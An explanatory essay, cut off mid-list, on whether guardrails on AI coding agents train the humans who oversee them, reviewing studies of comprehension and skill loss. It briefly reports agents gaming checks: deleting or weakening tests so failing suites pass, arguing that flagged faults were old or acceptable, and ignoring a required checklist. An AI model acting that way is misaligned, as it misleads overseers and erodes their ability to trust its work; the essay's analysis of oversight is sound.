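# Can guardrails on AI coding tools train the humans who oversee them?

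## What are these guardrails, and what does an overseer need to know?

AI coding tools write and change software in response to instructions in ordinary language. Early tools completed the line a programmer was typing. A coding agent reads a project's files, edits them, and runs commands and tests, continuing through many steps until it finishes the task or gets stuck. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used examples. The operator, the person who directs the agent and answers for its output, may write very little of the code.

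Supervising an AI coding agent requires oversight capacity, the operator's ability to notice, diagnose and correct the agent's mistakes. Programmers used to acquire most of that ability by writing code and fixing their own mistakes, which is the work agents now do. Companies have added guardrails to these agents, which are enforced rules or steps that limit what the tool may do, or what its user must do before using its output. Most guardrails exist to keep faulty code and dangerous commands away from important systems. Whether a guardrail also trains the person who has to pass through it depends a good deal on the type of guardrail and what it is compared with.

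### One change, from request to merge

In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers supervise agents on tasks from their own projects, then had each draw a diagram of the process. The developers planned, let the agent run while they watched or did something else, and reviewed what came back. If it was wrong, they instructed the agent again or fixed the code by hand.

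For example, an online shop might have a function (a named piece of code that does one job) that charges a customer's card and tries again if the payment company's server doesn't answer within a few seconds. Some customers are charged twice, because a request that got no answer may still have gone through. The usual fix is to give each payment a unique label and send it with every attempt, so that the payment company can recognise repeats and ignore them.

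The operator asks the agent to stop the double charges. The agent searches the project's source code and proposes a plan. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's plan mode ordinarily blocks edits until the operator approves the plan. The operator can then check each edit or let the agent proceed.

When the agent starts editing, the permission mode determines what it may do without asking. In Manual mode, it asks for approval before most file edits, commands and network connections. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews actions in the operator's place and blocks those it classes as risky. Manual mode used to be the default, but Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced a switch to auto mode for most paid plans from August, and recent versions of the program start in auto mode on nearly all of them. A sandbox is a closed-off environment that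 limits which files and network addresses a command can reach once it runs, regardless of who or what approved it.

The agent then writes a test, a short program that runs the code on a known case and checks the result. The test uses a fake payment server that ignores the first attempt and accepts the second, and it checks that both attempts carried a label and that the payment went through. But the agent has put the line that creates the label inside the loop that repeats the attempt, so each attempt gets a new label. The payment company therefore sees two separate purchases, and the customer still pays twice. The test passes anyway because it never compares the labels. Experienced users worry about this sort of fault. *Hedwig* (2026), which presents a design for adjustable oversight of agents, surveyed 21 of them. Of these, 13 named subtle bugs that pass review as a leading concern, and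 12 named the gradual loss of their own understanding of the codebase.

Automatic checks run when the agent saves its work as a commit, a recorded set of changes. *GenAI-based development platform* (Richardson, 2026) describes four layers of them. The agent's instructions contain a checklist. A script called a hook runs at every commit and blocks it if tests or security checks fail. A server repeats much of this when it receives the code, and a last set of checks applies to the pull request, the formal proposal to add the change to the team's shared code. Richardson did not want to rely on the checklist alone because the agent often failed to follow it and tended to argue that faults flagged by a checking tool were old or acceptable. The payment fix would probably pass all four layers because it breaks no written rule.

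The remaining guardrail is review, in which someone reads the diff, a line-by-line display of what changed, and approves it or sends it back. On GitHub, where many teams keep their code, pull requests from the Copilot agent begin as drafts, and the person who asked for the change cannot approve it, according to Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks*. According to GitHub's documentation, the server's automatic workflows also wait by default until a person has inspected the changes and clicked a button. Approving the pull request permits the merge, which adds the change to the main version of the software.

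The reviewer who approves a change no longer always has to be human. In September, GitHub introduced an option, off by default, that lets administrators count Copilot's review toward a project's required approvals (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). Monperrus (2026) goes further in *The End of Code Review*, proposing to drop compulsory human review altogether.

### Four kinds of guardrail

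All the steps in this sequence can stop the work, but they differ in what it takes to restart it.

| Kind | In the payment fix | What satisfies it | What it acts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the agent | A sandbox with no route to live payment records; a hook that refuses commits when tests fail | The command or code meets a fixed rule | The code and the agent's actions |
| Approval gate | Consent to the plan, to a command, or to the merge | A person agrees | The code, through a person's decision |
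| Comprehension gate | The operator has to explain why a second attempt cannot charge the customer again | A person shows that they understand | The person, and through them the code |
| Required work without AI | The operator has to write the test for double charges by hand | A person does the work | The person, and the part of the code they write |

A limit on the agent protects the shop's customers equally well whether the operator is an expert or absent. That is its great strength, but also a reason to expect it to teach the operator little. A failed test could teach the operator something if they had to find out why it failed, but the failure usually goes straight back to the agent. In Richardson's set-up, a failed quality check on a pull request can prompt an agent to push a corrected version, so the operator may never learn that there was a fault.

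Approval gates require a person to act, but they record only consent. A developer can click the approve button without having read the change. The security organisation OWASP recommends explicit approval before any merge in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, but it also says that the approval "indicates the developer has reviewed and understood the change". In the survey behind *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), developers who found monitoring and interruptions more demanding were also more inclined to agree that they approved code they did not fully understand. By Anthropic's count, Claude Code users accept 97% of permission prompts but only 61% of plans, so the form of the request seems to matter too.

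Adding approvers makes the gate stricter, but it is still the same kind of gate. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-led programming, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" at Amazon that required two-person review and formal documentation for changes to around 335 critical systems. Requiring two signatures does not by itself force anyone to think a change through, though writing the documentation may well force some people to.

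Comprehension gates are much less common. The clearest example is VibeCheck, an add-on for the code editor Cursor. Sankaranarayanan (2026) built it for an experiment with novices, described in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*. When participants tried to insert AI-written code, a window blocked them and they had to explain the code's causal logic. Another AI model scored the explanation from 1 to 5. Participants could insert the code if they scored at least 3, which required explaining how its parts interact. Those who scored lower received guiding questions.

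For the payment fix, the answer "it adds a unique label to each attempt" should fail because it only restates the code. Giving each attempt a unique label is also the bug. A passing answer would have to explain what the payment company does with the label, and someone who works that out has a fair chance of realising that the labels must match. The gate does not have to be software. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026) uses the same term for a student's private rule of rewriting AI code and making sure they understand it before using it. But a private rule is easy to drop in a busy week, and it counts as a guardrail only once someone enforces it.

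The same goes for much of the work done without AI. Claude Code has a Learning style that leaves small, strategic pieces of the program for the developer to write, but developers choose whether to use it. OWASP advises people to write security-critical tests themselves, and this advice becomes a guardrail when an employer requires it.

Some guardrails don't fit clearly into one kind. In an experiment with 54 computer science students, *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) compared a group using a coding agent with a group using a chatbot that could not see their code and supplied at most five lines of generic code at a time. The chatbot's restriction was a limit on the tool, but it also obliged the students to write the program themselves. For training, the useful thing to look at is how much thinking a guardrail leaves for the person to do.

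### What the operator has to be able to do

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, name four skills and consider what each contributes to supervising AI-written code. Code reading means working out what code does. In the payment fix, an operator would use it to see that the label changes on every pass through the loop. Debugging means tracing a symptom, such as the two charges, to its cause. Conceptual understanding means knowing the principles behind the tools, such as why a missing reply is different from a failed payment. Shen and Tamkin expect the fourth skill, writing code line by line, to lose importance relative to designing whole systems, and they left it out of their experiment's quiz.

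Judging a design is harder to put in a quiz. *The role of developer skills in agentic coding* (2025), a memo by a developer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, gives examples from daily work. An agent ran out of memory while building a program and raised the memory limit without asking why the build needed so much. Another time it started converting every component of an interface at once, where a cautious developer would have converted one first and checked that it worked with the rest of the system. It also attributed a failed build to the wrong setting, which the developer caught quickly, having seen the same problem many times. Agents have improved a great deal since March 2025, and these mistakes may now be rare. The payment fix calls for the same judgment, because an agent might have simply lengthened the wait before a retry, making double charges less frequent and harder to trace.

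Operators also need to know when to distrust a result that looks fine. OWASP warns that agents sometimes get a failing test suite to pass by deleting tests or weakening what they check, and tests written by the same agent as the code provide no independent assurance. Someone reviewing the payment fix should check who wrote the test before relying on it. The Thoughtworks developer describes the related skill of recognising early that a session has gone wrong and starting again or doing the job by hand.

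None of this has been tested as an account of what an overseer needs to know. Shen and Tamkin took their four skills from the ways computing courses examine students, and the memo is one experienced person's account. Some traditional skills may not matter. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), a survey comparing programming with and without AI, suggests that developers break problems into parts less often when they use AI, but it doesn't settle whether directing an AI well requires that skill.

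Code comprehension is knowing what a particular piece of code does and why, whereas general programming skill also applies to other code. Balepur and colleagues make the same distinction and list how researchers have measured comprehension, by asking people to recall code, trace what it does, debug it or extend it. An operator who understands the payment fix knows where this function creates its label, but would need general skill to spot the same mistake next month in a hotel booking system.

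People can come to understand code better without gaining much skill. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) links asking the AI questions to better understanding of the code at hand, but cautions that one session of doing so does not give a novice the knowledge to build the next thing. A comprehension gate checks only comprehension, so showing that passing many of them builds skill would take separate evidence.

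### Performance, learning and the three comparisons

Psychologists have long distinguished performance, which can be observed during practice, from learning, a change that persists after a delay and transfers to new problems. The review *Learning versus performance* (2015) found that performance is often an unreliable guide to learning, that some training conditions improve one while worsening the other, and that people commonly mistake how well practice is going for how much they are learning.

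Coding agents widen the gap between performance and understanding, because the agent does much of the work. Balepur and colleagues found that students' background knowledge and the type of AI tool they used explained about 40% of the variation in their comprehension scores. Adding how well each student's program worked raised that only to 42%, so a working program was almost no evidence that the student understood it.

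Cognitive offloading means handing mental work to a tool, and people did it long before AI. The review *Cognitive Offloading* (2016) gives setting a reminder on a phone as one example. Offloading does no harm when the work was a distraction, and an expert who lets the agent handle punctuation and boilerplate has more attention left for the design. Sankaranarayanan, following the educational psychologist Paul Kirschner, calls it "outsourcing" when a novice also hands over the reasoning that would have taught them something. Clicking "accept" on the same suggestion can be offloading for one person and outsourcing for another, which makes it hard to write a single rule for both.

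To find out what a person can do alone, researchers have to give an unaided test, which means taking the AI away. Studies differ in how strictly they do this. Shen and Tamkin barred AI from their quiz. Sankaranarayanan switched the AI off, planted a fault in each participant's program and allowed 30 minutes to repair it. Balepur and colleagues thought a complete ban would be too hard to enforce online, so they let students keep the restricted chatbot while extending their programs. All three tests came soon after the original task, so they measure fresh comprehension more than lasting skill.

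Even with a good unaided test, whether a guardrail trains people depends on what it is compared with. Three comparisons are in use.

- **Against unrestricted AI:** do people who work behind the guardrail end up more capable than people who use the same tool freely?
- **Against working without AI:** do they end up as capable as people who did the work themselves?
- **Against the operator's own earlier level:** is this person better or worse than before?

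Whether a guardrail appears to help learning can depend on what it is compared with. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave high-school mathematics students GPT-4 for practice, with or without safeguards, and then took it away. Students who had used the plain version did worse than students who had never had AI, and the safeguards largely removed that harm. The safeguarded tutor was clearly better than unrestricted AI, but compared with working without AI it had mostly avoided a loss, which is a weaker result for a teaching tool.

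Comparing operators with their own past requires measuring the same people before and after, and the results mean different things for beginners and veterans. Beginners start with so little skill that nearly any practice improves it, including practice that teaches far less than writing the code would have. A veteran working under a strict guardrail may outscore colleagues who use agents freely and still be worse at debugging than two years earlier. A company whose staff already use agents and will keep using them mostly needs to compare the guardrail with unrestricted AI, while a university deciding whether to allow agents in a first-year course needs to compare it with no AI. If the online shop is counting on its one senior engineer to repair the payment system by hand during an outage, it needs to know whether that engineer still has the skill to do it.

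## What happens to understanding when nothing is enforced?

Four experiments from 2026 let people program with AI however they liked, then tested how well they understood the code or the tools. In all four, the people who used AI freely understood less on average, but the size of the loss varied a lot, and on a few measures there was none.

### Learning a new library with a chatbot

Shen and Tamkin hired 52 programmers through a crowd-work platform, more than half of them with at least seven years' experience. All wrote Python every week, but none had used Trio, a Python library for asynchronous programming. An asynchronous program starts a slow job, such as a request to a payment company, and does other work until the job finishes. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and then a function that fetched records and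 handled missing ones.

Everyone could read the instructions and search the web. A random half also had a chat assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete, correct solution on request. Shen and Tamkin encouraged this half to use the assistant but did not tell them how. All 52 participants then took a 14-question quiz on Trio without AI.

The programmers who had the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on average, out of a possible 27. Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% difference, but 4.15 out of 27 is about 15 percentage points. The gap was 0.738 standard deviations (Cohen's d), so if the scores were roughly bell-shaped, the average programmer without AI beat about three-quarters of those who had it. The p-value was 0.010, meaning a gap at least this large would occur about one time in a hundred if the assistant made no difference.

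The assistant did not save a significant amount of time (p = 0.391), partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. Everyone with the assistant completed both tasks. The group without it learned more, even though four of its 26 members ran out of time on the second task.

The gap was widest on the debugging questions and narrowest on code reading. Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned this breakdown, so it deserves less weight than the overall score, but their screen recordings suggest a reason for it. The median programmer without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the median programmer with AI. Some of those errors were instructive. For example, if a programmer calls one of Trio's asynchronous functions without the keyword "await", Python prints a warning and doesn't run the function. Getting rid of the warning requires learning how such functions work,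 which the quiz tested, but a programmer who pastes in correct code never sees the warning.

Some people retyped the assistant's code by hand instead of pasting it. They took longer, but their quiz scores were not noticeably better. The groups were small and people chose whether to paste or type, but the result is a discouraging sign for any guardrail that only slows people down.

The pilot studies also suggest how often people break a rule that isn't enforced. In the first, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. Stricter warnings in the second reduced this only to about 25%. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another platform and checked screen recordings. The participants were crowd workers paid a flat fee, and employees may be more obedient, but a company that requires some work to be done without AI shouldn't assume that employees comply if it never checks.

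### Six ways of using the assistant

The programmers who had the assistant used it in very different ways. Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and described six patterns of use, which cover 24 of the 26 people.

| Pattern | What the programmers did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, then comprehension | Had the AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
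| Hybrid code and explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts, and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Delegation | Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Progressive reliance | Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Iterative debugging | Kept asking the AI to fix or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

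Delegators scored 39%, and people who delegated and then asked follow-up questions scored 86%. The table doesn't show that a guardrail forcing everyone to ask follow-up questions would raise scores greatly.

The table can't support that conclusion, because the programmers chose their own patterns. The two people at the top may have been more curious than the rest, or better programmers, and either would raise a quiz score even if the questions had no effect. Each one's score also counts for half the group's average. And a question that someone has to ask to proceed may not have the same effect as one they ask because they want the answer. To find out whether forcing a pattern works, researchers have to assign it at random, as Sankaranarayanan did with the compulsory explanations in VibeCheck.

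The people who used AI and still learned the library saved hardly any time by using it. Those in the table's three high-scoring patterns took 22 to 24 minutes, compared with about 23 for the group without AI and 19.5 for delegators.

### Building a game with an agent

With a chat assistant, the programmer still has to put the code in place and get it running. Balepur and colleagues tested a coding agent, which does that too. Their 54 students had 50 minutes to build a web version of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board, where each player places two symbols per turn and wins by filling a row or column. Half used Aider, an open-source agent running GPT-4.1, and could accept or reject its edits. The other half used the chatbot that gave only short generic snippets, which ran the same model. It also refused to debug their code. Its instructions capped snippets at three lines, although Balepur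 and colleagues describe a limit of five.

After submitting the game, each student took a surprise test of 12 questions that another AI model had tailored to their code. Six tested recall, asking which names appeared in the code and which of two equivalent snippets was the student's own. The other six tested reasoning, asking what a piece of code was for and how changing it would affect the website.

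| Question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names are in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if it changed? | 74% | 75% |

The largest gap was in recognising their own code, where agent users did little better than the 50% they could have got by guessing. But this question mostly measures whether someone wrote the code, and a supervisor seldom needs to know which of two equivalent versions is in the file. Not knowing what a piece of code is for is a more serious problem, and the gap on that question was 23 points. On the last question, which is closest to how a reviewer judges a change, the two groups did equally well. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that agent users still understood how the website behaved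 without knowing its code. If agent users did understand the website's behaviour, the harm to oversight is smaller than the overall scores imply.

The second measure was a practical test in which students had 20 minutes to add a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button to their game. Everyone now used the restricted chatbot. The former agent users scored about 4 percentage points higher, but the uncertainty ranged from 16 points lower to 24 points higher. They also started with better code, because the agent had completed more of the original game. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for how well each student's first game worked, the agent users did worse than the chatbot users. They estimated that the better starting code raised agent users' scores by about 18 points, while weaker comprehension lowered them by about 20.

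The reversal is weaker evidence than the unadjusted comparison. The study randomly assigned students to the agent or the chatbot, but whether their first game worked wasn't random. Nearly everyone with the agent finished a good game, while mostly the stronger programmers did with the chatbot. Matching students on their first game therefore compares strong programmers in the chatbot group with average ones in the agent group. Balepur and colleagues also adjusted for scores on a 12-question background quiz, which helps, but a quiz that short can't measure every part of a programmer's ability.

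The experiment tested one guardrail by comparing a restricted AI tool with an unrestricted one. Students with the restricted tool understood more of their code (84% to 67%, averaged across the four kinds of question) but finished less of the task. Because both groups used AI, the experiment can't show whether agent users understood less than they would have by working alone, although that seems likely.

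Chatbot users didn't enjoy the tool much. On a five-point scale, they rated their wish to use it again at 2.7 and their wish to use the agent next time at 3.9. One student called the chatbot "totally useless". Given the choice, most people probably won't pick the tool that makes them write the code.

Some agent users reviewed more carefully than others. Seven students accepted edits file by file, at least some of the time, and averaged 78% on the comprehension questions. Six sometimes let edits through by sending their next request, and averaged 62%. The careful reviewers had also scored higher on the background quiz, 71% to 60%, so their higher comprehension scores may have come from what they already knew. They still scored below the chatbot users' average on comprehension.

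### Remembering code and finding faults in it

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh and Vassar, 2026) examined how well such knowledge lasts by retesting students two days later. Undergraduates at the University of New South Wales had 30 minutes to work on three short C programming problems. Some had ChatGPT-4.5, and the rest had Google with its AI features switched off. The analysis covers 55 students, nearly all with a year or less of experience in C.

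The ChatGPT users' programs scored 89%, and the Google users' scored 69%. But on a ten-question recall quiz, the ChatGPT users scored 41% immediately and 39% after 48 hours, while the Google users scored 53% and 52%. The two groups forgot at about the same rate, so the ChatGPT users had taken in less to begin with. After two days, 41% of the ChatGPT users could not recall any line of code they had submitted, compared with 4% of the Google users.

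Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI-coding tools could be breaking the junior engineer pipeline*, reported the result as a warning about how junior developers become senior ones, but noted that the study was small and tested only students. The quiz was also fairly narrow, mixing general programming concepts with details of these particular problems, and nobody had to repair or extend a program. The ChatGPT users spent less time on the work, about 16 minutes compared with 24, and Bergh and Vassar could not separate the effect of less time from the effect of less thought. They also cite an earlier experiment with novices learning Python that found no significant effect of AI on retention, immediately or a week later.

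The averages combine two different groups. Fifteen of the ChatGPT users pasted in the problem and accepted the solution, while 14 wrote their own code and used ChatGPT to check or debug it. One other student, whom Bergh and Vassar left out of the analysis, tried to use ChatGPT as a tutor by asking for hints and questions instead of answers. The conversation kept repeating itself until time ran out, with the second problem unfinished and the third not started. The student had in effect created a personal guardrail with a tool that wasn't built for it, and would have got more done by copying.

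Remembering code is useful to an operator, whose job is to find the faults in it. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) directly measured how well 35 students, academics and professional developers could find faults. Each participant wrote one small Java program by hand and another with a chatbot, and read only the description of a third. The experimenters then planted four faults in each of the first two programs, such as a plus changed to a minus or a count that was off by one, and five in a ready-made version of the third. Participants had to find the faults without running the code or using any other tool.

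Participants found 88.5% of the faults in code they had written by hand, 80% in code they had produced with an AI chatbot, and 67% in code they had never seen. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, Oertel and colleagues estimated the time per fault at 32.5 seconds for handwritten code, 41.6 for AI-assisted code and 87.2 for unseen code. The difference between the first two was only just statistically significant (p = 0.043). By this measure, people understood AI-assisted code somewhat less well than code they had written by hand, but much better than code they had never seen.

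Using the chatbot cut the average programming time from almost 25 minutes to 14 and a half, and added half a minute to the search for faults. Many employers would be very happy with that trade. But participants also missed 20% of the faults in AI-assisted code, compared with 11.5% in their own, and in a payment system one missed fault can do far more harm than ten saved minutes are worth. Participants said they had found 59% of the faults in their handwritten code by remembering the original, compared with 34% in the AI-assisted code. That advantage from memory would presumably fade over the following weeks.

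The chatbot users still wrote prompts, fitted the answers into a program and got it to pass the experimenters' tests. An operator who hands a whole task to an agent and never reads the result does less of the work, and might be no better at finding faults than people were with code they hadn't seen before, when they missed a third of them.

Other small studies found less of a difference. Oertel and colleagues cite one with 21 developers that found no major gap in comprehension between working with AI and without it, and another in which Copilot improved performance in an existing codebase but not comprehension. The average harm may be modest in some settings, and it seems to depend heavily on how people work. In Oertel and colleagues' own experiment, participants who relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task understood significantly less. Ten participants admitted to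 checking the AI's code only superficially, including one who stopped once the tests passed and called the rest "a problem for my future self."

### What working developers report

Experiments like these last an hour or two. Surveys can cover months of real work, but they record what people believe about themselves. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed professional engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025, and 95 of them answered both times. In the second round, 82% of respondents said they spent less time writing code when they used AI. Among those who answered twice, effort had shifted from creating code towards reviewing, testing and debugging it. Vella and Blincoe call the work of directing, evaluating and correcting AI "supervisory engineering work".

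If those reports are accurate, engineers are getting less of the practice that used to build their skills just as their work depends more on judging code. That is a reason to worry, but the reports don't measure skill. The questionnaire included questions about skill development, but the published paper leaves out the answers. One engineer raised the subject unprompted, writing that with AI "you get a working solution, but not understanding why".

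A second, more recent survey asked about learning directly. *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (Jahan, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 137 software professionals in Bangladesh in June, 93% of whom used AI several times a day. Most respondents (64%) said AI had significantly helped them learn new concepts or technologies. When asked which problems they had experienced, 74% selected over-dependence on AI, 64% selected reduced understanding of generated code, and 64% selected skill degradation.

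The two sets of answers are compatible, since a developer can learn from AI what a new library is for while getting worse at writing code with it. The wording may have inflated the second set, because respondents ticked items on a ready-made list of problems. Jahan and colleagues also say that the responses don't establish a measurable change in ability.

In their follow-up interviews, 19 of 20 developers said they built up their own understanding before handing unfamiliar work to AI. But one of the 20 had built a project in an unfamiliar technology and could check what the project did but not its code. Another admitted to sometimes submitting AI code without adequate review, and said that "my level of human thinking has dropped a lot". A third had generated about 65,000 lines in five days and, after two weeks of reviewing, still hadn't looked at every file.

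The reliability of such reports depends on what people are judging. When Balepur and colleagues asked students how well they understood the program they had just made, the ratings tracked their test scores. Oertel and colleagues found much the same, although 18 of 33 participants rated their handwritten and AI-assisted code equally. So people seem to judge fairly well whether they understand code they have just finished. They are less reliable about AI's broader effects. Vella and Blincoe cite a randomised trial in which AI made developers 19% slower, although they believed it had made them 20% faster. Neither survey tested anyone's skills, so developers who feel rusty may have lost skill, or may only have noticed that they write less code.

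### Longer work and stronger agents

All four experiments used models that are now old. Shen and Tamkin used GPT-4o, Balepur and colleagues GPT-4.1, Bergh and Vassar ChatGPT-4.5, and Oertel and colleagues a small open model, Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning mode off. Bergh and Vassar wrote their statistical analysis with Claude Code running Claude Fable 5.1, a far stronger tool than the one they had given their students. Only Balepur and colleagues tested an agent, and that agent worked on three files for less than an hour.

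Shen and Tamkin expect today's agents to do more harm than their chatbot did, because an agent requires even less from its user. Their recordings give this some support, since the people who handed over all the work were among the lowest scorers. A stronger agent also makes fewer mistakes, so its operator would see fewer of the errors from which the control group seems to have learned to debug.

Better tools might also do less harm. In Balepur and colleagues' study, agent users whose JavaScript was shorter understood their programs better, and a better model might write shorter code if its developers trained it to. It could also explain its work better than GPT-4.1 did. Balepur and colleagues suggest that plan mode, an existing feature, might help, but they didn't test it.

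Every experiment also compared AI-assisted work with programs that a person could write by hand in under an hour. No developer could write 65,000 lines by hand in five days, so the realistic alternatives for work of that size are a smaller project, a slower agent or more reviewers. The experiments don't show how much an operator would understand under any of those.

None of the studies lasted long enough to show what happens to skill over time. The longest gap between the work and a test was 48 hours, in Bergh and Vassar's study, and none measured whether experienced programmers lost abilities they already had. A small deficit on each task might add up over a year, or it might shrink if people went back and learned the parts they kept needing.

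Working with AI could even teach people more in the long run, because they would encounter more to learn from. In Shen and Tamkin's early pilots, which had five tasks, people with AI completed more tasks and so encountered more of the library's concepts. Shen and Tamkin cut the number of tasks to two, partly to remove that advantage. This was the right decision for isolating what each task teaches, but the advantage would remain in a real job. An engineer at the online shop might use an agent to deal with five payment faults in the time it once took to fix one by hand. None of these experiments measured whether five brief encounters teach as much as one long one.

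## When does a constraint help people learn?

Teachers and designers of training software constrained learners long before AI could write code. They disabled menus, held back answers and made students attempt a problem before showing them how to solve it. Many of these constraints helped, and psychologists have proposed several reasons why. Others made no difference or left learners dependent on them.

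### Removing mistakes that teach nothing

In the early 1980s, a new user of an office word processor could easily choose a function they didn't need and get stuck. Carroll and Carrithers (1984), in *Blocking Learner Error States in a Training-Wheels System*, disabled such functions in a commercial word processor. In two experiments, one with people learning by doing and one with people learning from written instructions, beginners learned more efficiently on the restricted version. A training-wheels interface usually shows the blocked options greyed out, so the screen looks familiar when the learner moves to the full program.

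In *Prompting, feedback and error correction in the design of a scenario machine*, Carroll and Kay restricted users further, to a single path through the program. These users also got started better than people who trained on the ordinary word processor, and a version that prompted them and corrected their errors automatically was particularly efficient. But getting started is an early stage of learning, and users who never leave the path don't practise recovering from errors. Carroll (1987) tested a short manual that trained people to recognise and recover from errors, and learners progressed more efficiently with it than with a commercial manual.

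Both approaches can be right, because some mistakes teach much more than others. A beginner learning to write loops might run a command that overwrites the project's version history. They may then spend the afternoon recovering files and learn nothing about loops, so blocking the command helps them. The missing "await" in Shen and Tamkin's experiment was a more useful mistake, because correcting it meant learning how asynchronous functions work. A coding agent that silently fixes both mistakes also removes the chance to learn from the useful one. But an operator who will later supervise an agent with access to the project's history does need to learn what the dangerous command does.

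### Effort that pays off later

The psychologist Robert Bjork uses the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that make practice slower or more error-prone but improve what people remember later. Examples include spreading practice over several days and recalling an answer instead of rereading it. Retrieving something half-forgotten strengthens the memory more than seeing it again. An operator who fixed the shop's double charges last week could try to write the same protection for hotel bookings from memory before opening the old file. Copying the old code would be quicker and might produce a better program that afternoon.

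A constraint helps people learn only if it makes them practice the skill they are meant to learn. Retyping the assistant's code didn't noticeably help the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study, and a ten-second delay before the "accept" button works would probably help just as little, unless people spent the time reading the code.

Explaining something to oneself takes longer than reading it, but the extra time goes into understanding it. In her research on self-explanation, Michelene Chi studied learners who work out why each step of an example follows from the last. This effort can expose gaps in their understanding that reading leaves hidden. For example, an operator who tries to explain the payment fix may realise they don't know whether two attempts should carry the same label. They still have to find the answer, and a confident wrong explanation could leave them worse off. Comprehension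 gates such as VibeCheck depend on self-explanation.

Manu Kapur studied productive failure, an approach in which learners struggle with a problem before anyone teaches them the method. Most fail at first, but the attempt shows them what makes the problem hard, so they learn the method as an answer to questions they already have. Hou, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency*, point out that the struggle helps only if a later step brings the attempts together, for instance by comparing them with contrasting cases. A novice might first try to stop the double charges by waiting longer for a reply, then by searching the shop's own records for an earlier payment. An agent could then show a labeled solution and explain why each earlier idea would sometimes fail. If it only hands over working code after fifteen minutes, the novice has been frustrated without learning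 why those ideas would fail.

*Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance* (2026) tested a related arrangement on a task close to code review. Data-science students wrote hints about incorrect solutions, so they had to work out what was wrong. About 45% of the hints written without AI identified none of the mistakes, compared with 25% when students saw an AI-written hint from the start and 12.5% when they first wrote their own and then revised it with the AI's help. This is encouraging for having reviewers form their own opinion before reading an AI's. But those students still had the AI's hint when they finished, so their result measures assisted performance, and they might have been no better at finding the next mistake alone.

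### Crutches, experts and workarounds

Research on physical skills suggests that too much feedback can hurt learning. If a coach tells a player after every throw how far it missed, the player improves quickly during practice. But according to the guidance hypothesis, the player may come to rely on the coach's comments instead of learning to judge the throw, and then do worse when the coach leaves. Commenting on only some of the throws makes the player perform worse in practice but can help the player retain more.

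Many guardrails for coding agents provide this constant feedback. A hook that runs the tests at every commit shows the operator whether the code passed. That's good for the shop's customers, but an operator who always waits for the result gets little practice in predicting it. Asking for a prediction before showing the test results might restore some of that practice. Hou and colleagues cite a similar problem with AI tutoring, in which step-by-step support raised accuracy during lessons but made weaker learners dependent on it.

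Guidance that helps novices becomes less useful as they learn, and can eventually hinder them, because they have to reconcile it with what they already know. Psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect. The engineer who designed the shop's payment system will learn very little by explaining retries again. Experienced people may also learn from help that does nothing for beginners. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) cites a study in which an AI drafting assistant improved senior patent lawyers' later unaided work but not that of their junior colleagues. A restriction that protects a trainee could therefore deprive a senior colleague of useful help.

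People also find ways around constraints, which education researchers call gaming the system. Hou and colleagues describe a tutoring tool that let students switch off its guardrails, and half of 885 students did. In another case, pupils working with an agent that only asked questions went from doing the minimum to refusing altogether. *Design and Deployment of a Course-Aware AI Tutor* (2026) reports that some programming students kept trying to get complete solutions from a tutor designed to give hints. A professional developer can avoid a constraint even more easily by pasting the question into a different chatbot.

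Laziness explains only part of this. A learner who is completely stuck and can get only another question in reply has few honest ways to continue.

### How much help to withhold

Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who studied tutoring software, called the problem of how much help to give the assistance dilemma. Learners can finish a task without learning if they get too much help, or fail without learning if they get too little. The right amount depends on what the learner knows and changes as they improve, so no single setting works for everyone. Hou and colleagues note that reviews of this research recommend keeping a final hint that gives the answer, so that people who are stuck can move on.

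One response to the dilemma is fading, in which the tutor provides temporary support, called scaffolding, and withdraws it as the learner becomes more capable. *Agentic AI and Pedagogical Best Practice* (2026) identifies deciding when to withdraw support as the hard part for both human teachers and AI. A human tutor can ask a question and reduce the help when the answer is right, but an AI tutor that asks the same question might receive a corrected program, a remark about something else, or no reply.

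Hou and colleagues built a programming tutor, CoMeT, to deal with this. It divides each task into the decisions on which the program depends, and applies a ladder of support to one decision at a time. For the payment fix, the central decision is when to create the label. The ladder would work roughly like this:

1. The tutor asks when the program should create the label, and points to the part of the payment company's instructions that explains repeated requests.
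2. If the learner doesn't use that help, the tutor asks again with a more specific hint.
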